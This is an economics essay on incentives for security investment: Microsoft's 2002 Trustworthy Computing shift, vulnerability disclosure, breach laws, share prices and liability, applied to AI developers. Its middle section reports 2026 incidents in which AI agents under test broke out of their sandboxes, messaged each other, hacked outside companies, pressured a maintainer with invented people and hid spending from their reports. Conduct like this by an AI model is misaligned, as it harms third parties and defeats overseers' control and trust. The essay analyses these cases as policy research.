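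The day after Nimda appeared, Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, told businesses hit by both worms to start looking at alternatives to IIS immediately. The alternatives it named included Apache, a free program that already ran more than half of the world's websites. Michael Howard, then a security engineer at Microsoft, confirms in recollections the company published in 2022 that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS. Government buyers were unhappy too. By March 2002 the US Air Force's chief information officer, John Gilligan, was saying publicly that the Air Force would favour vendors with more secure products.

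Security had low status inside Microsoft. Christopher Budd, who joined the company's security response team in April 2001, writes in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the team was then part of the Windows Server marketing group. Its members kept a list of excuses other groups gave for not fixing flaws, such as "It's just a theoretical issue".

The group building .NET, Microsoft's new system for programs that rely on services over the internet, was the first to stop work. After Howard looked at some flaws the group found in October 2001, it paused development to train its engineers and look for more. In December he spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and left him a copy of a book he had co-written on secure programming. Gates had read it by the following Monday.

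On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every employee a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. It made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Windows development then stopped. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that more than 8,500 engineers spent two months reviewing millions of lines of code. Gates had expected the review to take 30 days. It cost over $100 million, about a third of one per cent of Microsoft's revenue that year, or roughly $12,000 per engineer. That figure probably covers little more than the engineers' time and leaves out the cost of delaying the next version of Windows.

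Microsoft turned the one-off review into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory for most of its products in 2004. Engineers had to work out during design how someone might attack a product, run automatic checks on the code, and pass a final security review before release, so product managers could no longer leave security for a later version.

### Did the software get safer?

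Many people doubted that Microsoft meant it. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the memo as the company's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top and covered every product group. The Register suspected a "PR smokescreen", noting that Microsoft had taken years of public humiliation to make the change to its Outlook email program that Gates cited as good work. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, quotes a research engineer who called Microsoft's security "a catastrophe", but also Bruce Schneier, usually one of the company's harsher critics, who congratulated Gates.

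In July 2002, Gates told customers that email virus incidents had dropped dramatically. But according to Budd, the Slammer worm of January 2003 and the Blaster worm of August 2003 did more damage than the worms of 2001. The flaw that Blaster used was also present in Windows Server 2003, which had been through the big security review. Microsoft had compiled that version with a new automatic defence against this kind of flaw, so the worm couldn't take it over.

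Microsoft's own counts look better over a longer period. Researchers and attackers found 119 flaws in Windows XP in the year after its release in October 2001. They found 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, the first desktop version of Windows to go through the whole new procedure. In Microsoft's database software, the number found in the first three years fell from 34 for the 2000 version to 3 for the 2005 version.

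These counts depend on how hard people look for flaws. More researchers were looking in 2007 than in 2001, which makes Vista's lower number more impressive, but Vista also had fewer users, so attackers paid it less attention. The counts also come from Microsoft, which wanted to show an improvement, and they include no comparison with vendors that didn't change their methods. Still, a fall from 34 to 3 is hard to explain entirely by luck or lack of interest. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who contributed to Microsoft's 2022 recollections, thinks that exploitable flaws have become harder to find but that there are more places to look for them.

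### Why Microsoft changed when it did

The obvious explanation is that Microsoft feared losing customers, and a comparison with the year before supports it. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread through Outlook to millions of computers. Microsoft changed Outlook but didn't reorganise the company. Most of the victims used Windows on their desktops and had no practical alternative, whereas a company that ran its website on IIS could move to Apache. Microsoft reorganised only after serious damage reached a product that customers could abandon.

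Microsoft's plans for online services gave it another reason to put security first. It wanted people to store personal details with it and businesses to run their work through .NET, and nobody would do so without trusting the company. Gates wrote that without trustworthy computing, people "simply won't be willing -- or able" to use the rest of Microsoft's work. Flaws also matter more to a firm that sells a service, because it has to keep its customers, whereas buyers of a boxed program have already paid when a flaw comes to light. Consistent with this, the .NET group stopped work first, a few months before its product went on sale, and Windows followed.

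Regulation was also a threat, but a weaker one. In January 2002, a week before the memo, a panel of the US National Academies suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors liable for breaches. Privacy groups had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the security of Passport, Microsoft's login service, and Microsoft settled that case in August 2002. But Congress wasn't close to passing a law on software security, and Gates's memo is about customers.

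Microsoft's dominance may also have helped. Budd estimates that its security teams were responsible for protecting about 90% of the people on the internet. When one customer's infected computer attacked another, the victim was probably also a Microsoft customer, so Microsoft's own customers bore much of the loss that would have fallen on outsiders if the vendor had been small. Microsoft could also expect to gain if people trusted computers more. Its dominance helps explain why it was willing to spend so much, but not why it acted in 2002, because it had been just as dominant in 1999.

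The timing therefore fits best with two of these reasons together, that some customers could leave and that the company's next big product depended on trust. We can't separate their effects by looking at a single company, and a chief executive would talk about trust in a memo whatever the real motive. Luck may also have played a part. In Howard's account, Gates met somebody who could explain the problem to him, and without that meeting he might have acted later or less forcefully.

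### Google, Zoom and Microsoft's second turn

Google changed without much pressure from customers. In January 2010 it disclosed that intruders from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders got in through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Google almost immediately made encrypted connections the default for Gmail. Over the following years it rebuilt its internal systems so that employees no longer got access to anything just by being on the company network. Google had lost valuable property and could expect the same attackers to return, so its own losses were probably enough to justify the spending.

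Zoom's case looks more like Microsoft's in 2002. When the pandemic began, daily participants in its video meetings rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020. Strangers broke into meetings, and journalists found that Zoom's claims about its encryption were false. SpaceX banned the product, and New York's attorney general wrote to the company. On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, stopped work on new features for 90 days so that all its engineers could work on security and privacy. New York City's schools still dropped Zoom a few days later. Users could switch within minutes to similar products from Google, Microsoft and others, and Zoom could lose most of its users as quickly as it had just gained them.

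Microsoft later had to make security a priority again. In 2023 Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft started a new security programme that November. In its 2024 report, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The board cited Gates's memo and recommended that Microsoft consider putting off new features again. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security over other priorities, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

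The first change didn't last partly because Microsoft had become a different business. The Security Development Lifecycle was mainly a procedure for writing software, but Microsoft's failure with the stolen key was in running a service. It had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the theft.

The incentives had also weakened. A government department that keeps its email, documents and logins with Microsoft can't leave as easily as a website could leave IIS. Microsoft had begun to sell security as an extra, and the State Department discovered the intrusion in records that Microsoft provided only to customers on a more expensive plan. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had earlier put off fixing a different flaw in its login software, partly because admitting it might have endangered a large government contract. If that is right, the fear of losing customers,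 which had pushed Microsoft to improve security in 2002, helped delay this fix because these customers couldn't see the flaw.

### AI agents that broke into real companies

The closest AI equivalent of Code Red came in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test, called ExploitGym, asked AI agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages through one internal program. They exploited flaws in that program, reached the internet and left messages for each other.

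The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents looked for the answers on other companies' computers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other services. One of these was at the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*.

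OpenAI had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know what this meant. They rebuilt the affected program, and testing resumed. OpenAI also hadn't applied the instructions and controls that customers get in ChatGPT, which can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

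This is one of the clearer candidates for underinvestment in AI, because OpenAI already had much of the protection and the victims were outside the company. The estimate relies on some hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. OpenAI also had a reason to remove some safeguards, since it wanted to know what the models could do without them. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because OpenAI can monitor a test without changing it.

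OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built them. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's systems.

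Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than model failures, but later withdrew much of that defence. Its further assessment found that the models had ignored good evidence that their targets were real, and added a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

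The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in late July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5, and they made up about a fifth of all its runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

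The programmer and blogger Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. This is a fair criticism of AISI's test design, but it applies less well to the models' behavior, since nobody had asked them to deceive a stranger.

In each of these cases, the developer or its tester was supposed to contain the model, and outsiders suffered when it didn't, so the incentives are much like those for misuse. None of the cases involved stolen weights, a malicious customer or an attack on a user.

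### How 2026 compares with 2001

The damage was far less visible than in 2001. Anyone could see a defaced website, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed that Claude had broken in. Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July. Most of the other cases became public only because a developer or AISI searched its own records and published what it found. A company that didn't search, or didn't publish, would have avoided the embarrassment.

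Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was easier to assign than in 2001, when Microsoft could blame whoever wrote the worms and customers who hadn't installed its patches. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI connected the events on 20 July, but after that nobody could blame an unknown criminal. OpenAI's models had done the damage from OpenAI's own computers, and the company had records of their reasoning. Blame is less clear in the tests that Irregular and AISI built, and it would be much harder to assign if a criminal used an open model.

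AI companies' customers could switch providers more easily than most Microsoft customers could in 2001. In a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, 81% of businesses were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. But the firm also reports in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that switching costs are rising.

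OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, though. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected their data or its services. IIS customers had cleaned up their own servers after Code Red, while OpenAI's customers mostly read about a problem at another company. A customer who wanted to punish OpenAI might have moved to Anthropic, which disclosed its own break-ins nine days later. Even Hugging Face, the main victim, joined a programme that gives trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work, as OpenAI (2026) announced when it first admitted its role.

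AI developers can make some of the repairs themselves. OpenAI can isolate its test computers and monitor every run, whereas Microsoft had to persuade millions of customers to install each patch. Changing how the models behave is harder. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, and one of its new monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as not real. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and it can't isolate those.

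In 2026 there was an identifiable culprit and a partial fix, but little visible damage and few angry customers, so the incentive that best explains Microsoft's change in 2002 was mostly missing.

### What developers and customers changed

Both developers nevertheless slowed their own research, which they had been reluctant to do before. The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards it gets.

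| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Still had its largest planned training run on hold |
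| 31 August | Anthropic | Had resumed most reinforcement learning, after pausing the riskier kinds for several weeks |

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and how much because of its own policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had separately decided that Astra posed a "Critical" hacking risk, and its policy required a pause at that point. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI therefore kept the kind of promise that Anthropic had dropped in February, although breaking it after the attack would have been very awkward.

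OpenAI also had a private reason to act, because better containment protected the company as well as outsiders. The same agents had crashed one of its internal systems and taken full control of a research cluster. A model that can do that might also reach the company's most valuable files, and OpenAI's response included tighter control over access to model weights.

Some of the changes could outlast the pauses. OpenAI now requires its stronger models' reasoning to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most of its staff's use of AI agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and set conditions for outside testers. It also gave METR wide access to investigate the break-ins.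 AISI will no longer allow internet access by default and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that about 150 Anthropic product engineers began working on security, reliability and privacy in early April, around the time the company decided not to release its Mythos model to the public. The July incidents can't have caused that reassignment, because it began before they were known. Anthropic seems to have already been worried about what its models could do.

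It is doubtful whether the changes will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI and that market pressure would help decide how long the caution continued. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The pause may still have achieved something, since Microsoft also went back to selling Windows. In October, *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported further cases. In one, a model without funds for a coding task spent test currency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

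Politicians reacted quickly. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. They cited the Hugging Face break-in, although *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was ten days old and predated the disclosure. The bill would also require developers to report serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered that break-in. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a letter pressing it on questions it hadn't fully answered, including whether anyone had warned the company of the risk.

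The most public response from customers was an open letter on 27 August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat its defences as an emergency, and asks governments to pay to protect hospitals and water utilities. It asks AI developers to give defenders models, money and practical help, and to make AI agents traceable. It doesn't ask them to protect their model weights better or to contain their own tests.

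The letter tells organisations to demand better security in what they buy. This is its closest match to Gartner's 2001 advice, but Gartner named a product and told its customers which alternatives they could switch to. The letter was unlikely to do that because OpenAI and Anthropic were among its signatories.

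## Publishing flaws and breaches

Disclosing a flaw means telling the vendor or the public about a weakness that attackers could use. A researcher who publishes a flaw names the product, and its customers can then press the vendor about it. Disclosing a breach means telling the victims or the authorities about a successful attack, which firms usually do because a law requires it.

Publishing a flaw or a breach makes some of other people's losses a loss for the firm too. A published flaw embarrasses the vendor and gives customers a reason to leave. A published breach does the same, and the firm also has to pay for notification letters, call centres and perhaps new bank cards. Publishing a flaw is more likely to help attackers, because they can use it before a patch exists, whereas the thief in a breach already has the data.

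Many researchers therefore give the vendor a grace period, telling it about the flaw privately and publishing after a deadline.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long a public body should wait before publishing a flaw. The public body sets this grace period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs more to produce. While the flaw is secret, customers lose money only to attackers who discover it themselves, but after publication many more attackers know about it. The vendor bears only part of these losses, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can make it patch sooner by shortening the grace period.

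In a simplified version with invented numbers, producing a patch by day t costs $900,000/t, so a patch on day 30 costs $30,000. Until the patch arrives, the flaw costs customers $1,000 a day while it is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses.

| Policy | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch plus customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | Day 95 | $104,000 |
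| Publish after 30 days | Day 30 | $60,000 |
| Publish at once | Day 21 | $467,000 |

With a 30-day deadline, the vendor delivers the patch on the last day, because each day of delay would cost it $2,000 and save it less than $1,000 on the work. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch but by far the worst result. The deadline works best when the threat of publication is enough to get the flaw patched in time.

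The threat of publication can fail if the vendor bears very little of the loss. Suppose it bears a thousandth. Even after publication, delay costs it only $20 a day, so it misses the 30-day deadline and patches on day 212. The total cost is then about $3.7 million, compared with $950,000 if nobody had ever published the flaw. The best grace period in this case is 212 days, the shortest the vendor would meet.

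Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer grace period doesn't always produce a better patch. If users can protect themselves in the meantime, for example by switching off the affected feature, the public body should publish sooner, but this can leave users without such a workaround worse off.

### Deadlines and bounties in practice

Vendors seem to patch flaws faster once they are published. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if that chance rose from 1% to 2.5% a day, vendors would patch half their flaws in about 27 days instead of 69.

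That fits Jo's finding for browsers, though here too people may have published some flaws because a patch was nearly ready. Faster patches also don't guarantee fewer attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on decoy computers for *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006) and found that attacks spiked when vendors patched previously secret flaws. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor fixed.

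The best-known fixed deadline is that of Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in its own and other companies' software. Vendors get 90 days to patch a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. In 2021 the team began waiting another 30 days to publish the details when a vendor patched in time, so that users could install the patch first.

*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero sent them under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most of the flaws were in products from large companies such as Microsoft and Apple, which could lose customers over security flaws and have enough engineers to fix them. There was no comparison group without a deadline.

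Under a bug bounty, a vendor pays outsiders who report flaws to it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) reports that over three years Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Each program cost roughly as much as one full-time engineer and found far more flaws than one engineer would be likely to find. But a bounty that requires researchers to stay silent may weaken the pressure on the vendor to fix the flaws they report, because customers never hear about them.

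### More flaws than anyone can fix

By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded security flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, but that share was unchanged, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled.

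Large vendors can fix flaws at this scale, at least for now. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any full year before 2026. Smaller projects have more trouble. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) cites a VulnCheck count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and the ledger may be missing some repairs.

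A strict 90-day rule could therefore reveal thousands of unpatched flaws to attackers. Many of the maintainers are volunteers with no revenue to lose, and they bear hardly any of their users' losses, so they resemble the vendor with the thousandth share. Publicity may embarrass them, but it doesn't give them more time to fix flaws.

Extending every deadline is also risky, because attackers have AI too and may find the same flaws. In the worked example, if a secret flaw cost four times as much per day, the ideal patch date for society would move from day 30 to day 15. If patches also became four times as expensive because maintainers were swamped, the ideal date would return to day 30, but the total cost would quadruple. A vendor that still bore a tenth of the losses would miss a 30-day deadline by about 12 days.

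Reducing the work of patching would help more. AI can write patches, although a maintainer still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. An AI developer that reports a flaw with a tested repair leaves the maintainer much less work than one that reports only the flaw. Deadlines could also depend on how easily another model could find the flaw, since secrecy gives little protection if anyone with an AI subscription can rediscover the flaw.

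### Do breach notices reduce identity theft?

Breach laws work in a similar way but apply after an attack. By the end of 2009, 45 American states required firms to notify people whose personal data had been lost or stolen.

Breach disclosure laws make firms report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so counting breaches can't show whether the laws work. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) instead measures identity theft, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compares states before and after they passed a law, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%.

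The effect is modest. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so reducing breach-related thefts by 6.1% would prevent about 2% of all thefts with a known cause. The estimate also changed as the researchers added data. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version of the study, using data through 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. The complaints came from victims, many of whom don't know how thieves got their details (56% in one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite).

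The study also cannot show whether firms improved their security or people who received a letter froze their credit and cancelled their cards. Only improved security would be evidence that notification corrected underinvestment. This matters for AI because people have no equivalent of a credit freeze when somebody steals model weights.

Critics object that firms already bore about 90% of the cost of identity theft, which would leave little external loss for the laws to correct. Others worry that people who receive too many letters will ignore them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". One difficulty is that researchers often treat very different laws as one policy. In the 2000s, for example, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. A later study, summarised in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether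 data breach notification laws work*, tries to separate such laws by who must be told and who can enforce them.

### What share prices show

If disclosure hurts a firm, its share price should fall when the news comes out. An event study compares the share's return around the announcement with the return expected from the rest of the market. The difference is investors' estimate of the firm's private loss. It includes the victims' losses only if investors expect the firm to pay for them.

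| Study | What became public | Average effect on the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Telang and Wattal (2007) | Flaws in a vendor's software | Down 0.6% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Breaches of customers' personal data | Down 1.1% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | All kinds of cyber incident, 2012 to 2022 | Down 0.89%, but possibly chance |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Data breaches only | Down 1.3%, or $1.9 billion |

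Telang and Wattal found that a vendor's share price fell more when it had no patch ready, so investors gave vendors another reason to release a patch within the grace period. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, provide better evidence that managers notice. After attacks, firms cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened risk management.

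The results for cyber incidents in general are less certain. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues point out that attacked firms tend to be alike and that an attack on one can move the share prices of others. Earlier studies treated these movements as independent and so overstated the certainty of their results. After Maréchal and colleagues corrected for this, the average fall in share prices was no longer statistically significant. Data breaches still did measurable damage, especially in health care, but ransomware didn't.

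Investors seem to punish the loss of customers' data more reliably than other failures. This is discouraging for AI security, because the victims of a jailbreak are usually not the developer's customers.

### Publishing a jailbreak

A vendor can often fix a software flaw permanently, but a filter that stops one jailbreak may fail against a slightly different wording. Publishing a jailbreak therefore gives attackers a method to adapt, while the developer may have no complete fix. The developer also bears little of the loss, as in the example where a short deadline backfired. The case for deadlines is stronger for prompt injection, because the victims are often customers and can complain.

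The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. Zou and colleagues (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023) created strings of text on open models and tried them on closed ones. The strings worked about 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about 2% of the time on Claude 2. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing. A shared flaw makes it harder to give developers a grace period, because one leak ends it for all of them and the slowest developer needs the most time. Customers may also have no safer model to switch to. But software vendors patched faster when their rivals had the same flaw, and an 88% failure rate looks much worse when a rival's is 2%.

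A dispute in June 2026 had both problems. The US government flagged Anthropic models as dangerous because of a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the ability to find such flaws as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Publicity did put pressure on Anthropic, but the pressure came from the government, and experts disagreed about whether anything needed fixing.

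### Who may test a model, and who gets paid

Publication also depends on people being free to look for flaws. A researcher can install Windows on a spare computer and attack it without telling Microsoft. Testing a closed model requires an account, which the developer can suspend if the researcher breaks its rules against harmful requests. Developers' newer checks against hacking and distillation may make suspensions more likely, because a tester's requests look much like an attacker's.

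In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to promise not to take either step against researchers who follow agreed rules. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption from copyright law for this kind of AI research, partly because the obstacles came from companies' control of their own services.

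Developers invite some testing through bounties. OpenAI's general programme excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023, but the company later offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological misuse. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to beat an early version of its filters. It estimated that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and it paid four of them a total of $55,000. Spread over all the hours spent, that is about $15 an hour, which is cheap for expert labour.

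These prizes mainly cover the harms developers already worry about most. Someone who finds a reliable way to produce Bob's phishing emails may get nothing for reporting it, but could get some attention by posting it online. A bounty also lets the developer decide what the public learns.

### Duties to report AI incidents

Disclosure of the July 2026 break-ins was mostly voluntary, but California and the European Union now require reports of some AI incidents. California's requirement, in SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce that duty from August 2026 under the Act's timetable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that sets reporting deadlines. The table compares these rules with the one for companies on American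 stock exchanges.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Who learns about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Stolen weights or loss of control, if somebody dies or is injured; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | A state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including theft of weights | EU and possibly national authorities | 5 days for stolen weights, and 2 to 15 days for other incidents |
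| US stock market rules | A cyber incident that is important to investors | Everybody | 4 business days after the company decides that it is important |

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report that a spy has copied its weights if nobody was hurt in the process, even though the theft may be irreversible and the harm may come years later. The July break-ins didn't injure anyone either, so they would have been reportable only under the clause on deception, which excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code comes closer to requiring a report because it covers serious cyberattacks involving a model, but a developer might argue that a model still under test wasn't on the European market.

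Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, and it keeps useful details from attackers. But it also removes the shame and loss of customers that made public disclosure effective in pressuring software vendors. Buyers learn almost nothing about which company to avoid, though officials can warn other developers or press for changes.

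### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the third row of the table now applies to it. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the rule, explains that a listed company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident is material. If it is, the company must publish a notice, unless the Attorney General finds that this would endanger national security or public safety. Each annual report must also describe how the company manages cyber risk.

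Under the SEC's disclosure rule, an incident is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor, so a company can judge a failure that mostly hurts outsiders to be immaterial. In *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, Valdetero and van Wengen (2025) counted 41 companies that disclosed incidents over roughly a year from April 2024. Only 15 used the mandatory notice, and the other 26 disclosed voluntarily. The rule also defines an incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or information, so Anthropic might not have to file anything if Claude again broke into another company's computers, as it did in the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July.

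A theft of model weights would be different, because few things could matter more to Anthropic's investors. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. A fall of 1.3%, the average for a data breach in Maréchal and colleagues' study, would erase about $23 billion. That figure may be too high, because *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) found that share prices fell less at larger firms after mandatory notices. It may also be too low, because the weights are the company's product, and losing them could hurt it more than losing a customer list.

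An unlisted company would also lose future profits, but a listed company's share price would show the damage publicly each day, and the shares that managers and staff own would lose value at once.

The risk section of Anthropic's October filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (SecurityWeek, 2026).

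These warnings are striking for a company to write about its own product, but they also protect Anthropic, because investors who read them will find it harder to complain that they weren't told. The British banks' security hardware served a similar purpose. A general warning doesn't help an investor tell a developer at SL3 from one at SL4.

Google's experience gives little reason to expect that going public will greatly improve a developer's model security. Google has been listed since 2004, and its Gemini 4 Neon still did much worse than OpenAI's latest models at resisting chemical weapons jailbreaks.

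## Making the vendor pay for harm

Investors consider strangers' losses only if the firm will have to pay for them. The most direct way to make the firm pay is liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm it causes.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was less careful than it should have been. The best-known test comes from an American case of 1947, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

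B < P × L

Economists usually take P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. Suppose again that a $1 million measure lowers the yearly chance of a theft of weights from 3% to 2%, and that a theft costs the developer $80 million and outsiders $400 million. The measure saves outsiders $4 million a year in expected losses, so a developer that skips it is negligent. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost, assuming that every victim sues and the courts make no mistakes.

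| Rule | Without the measure | With the measure | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $2.4 million | $2.6 million | Skips it |
| Negligence | $14.4 million | $2.6 million | Buys it |
| Strict liability | $14.4 million | $10.6 million | Buys it |

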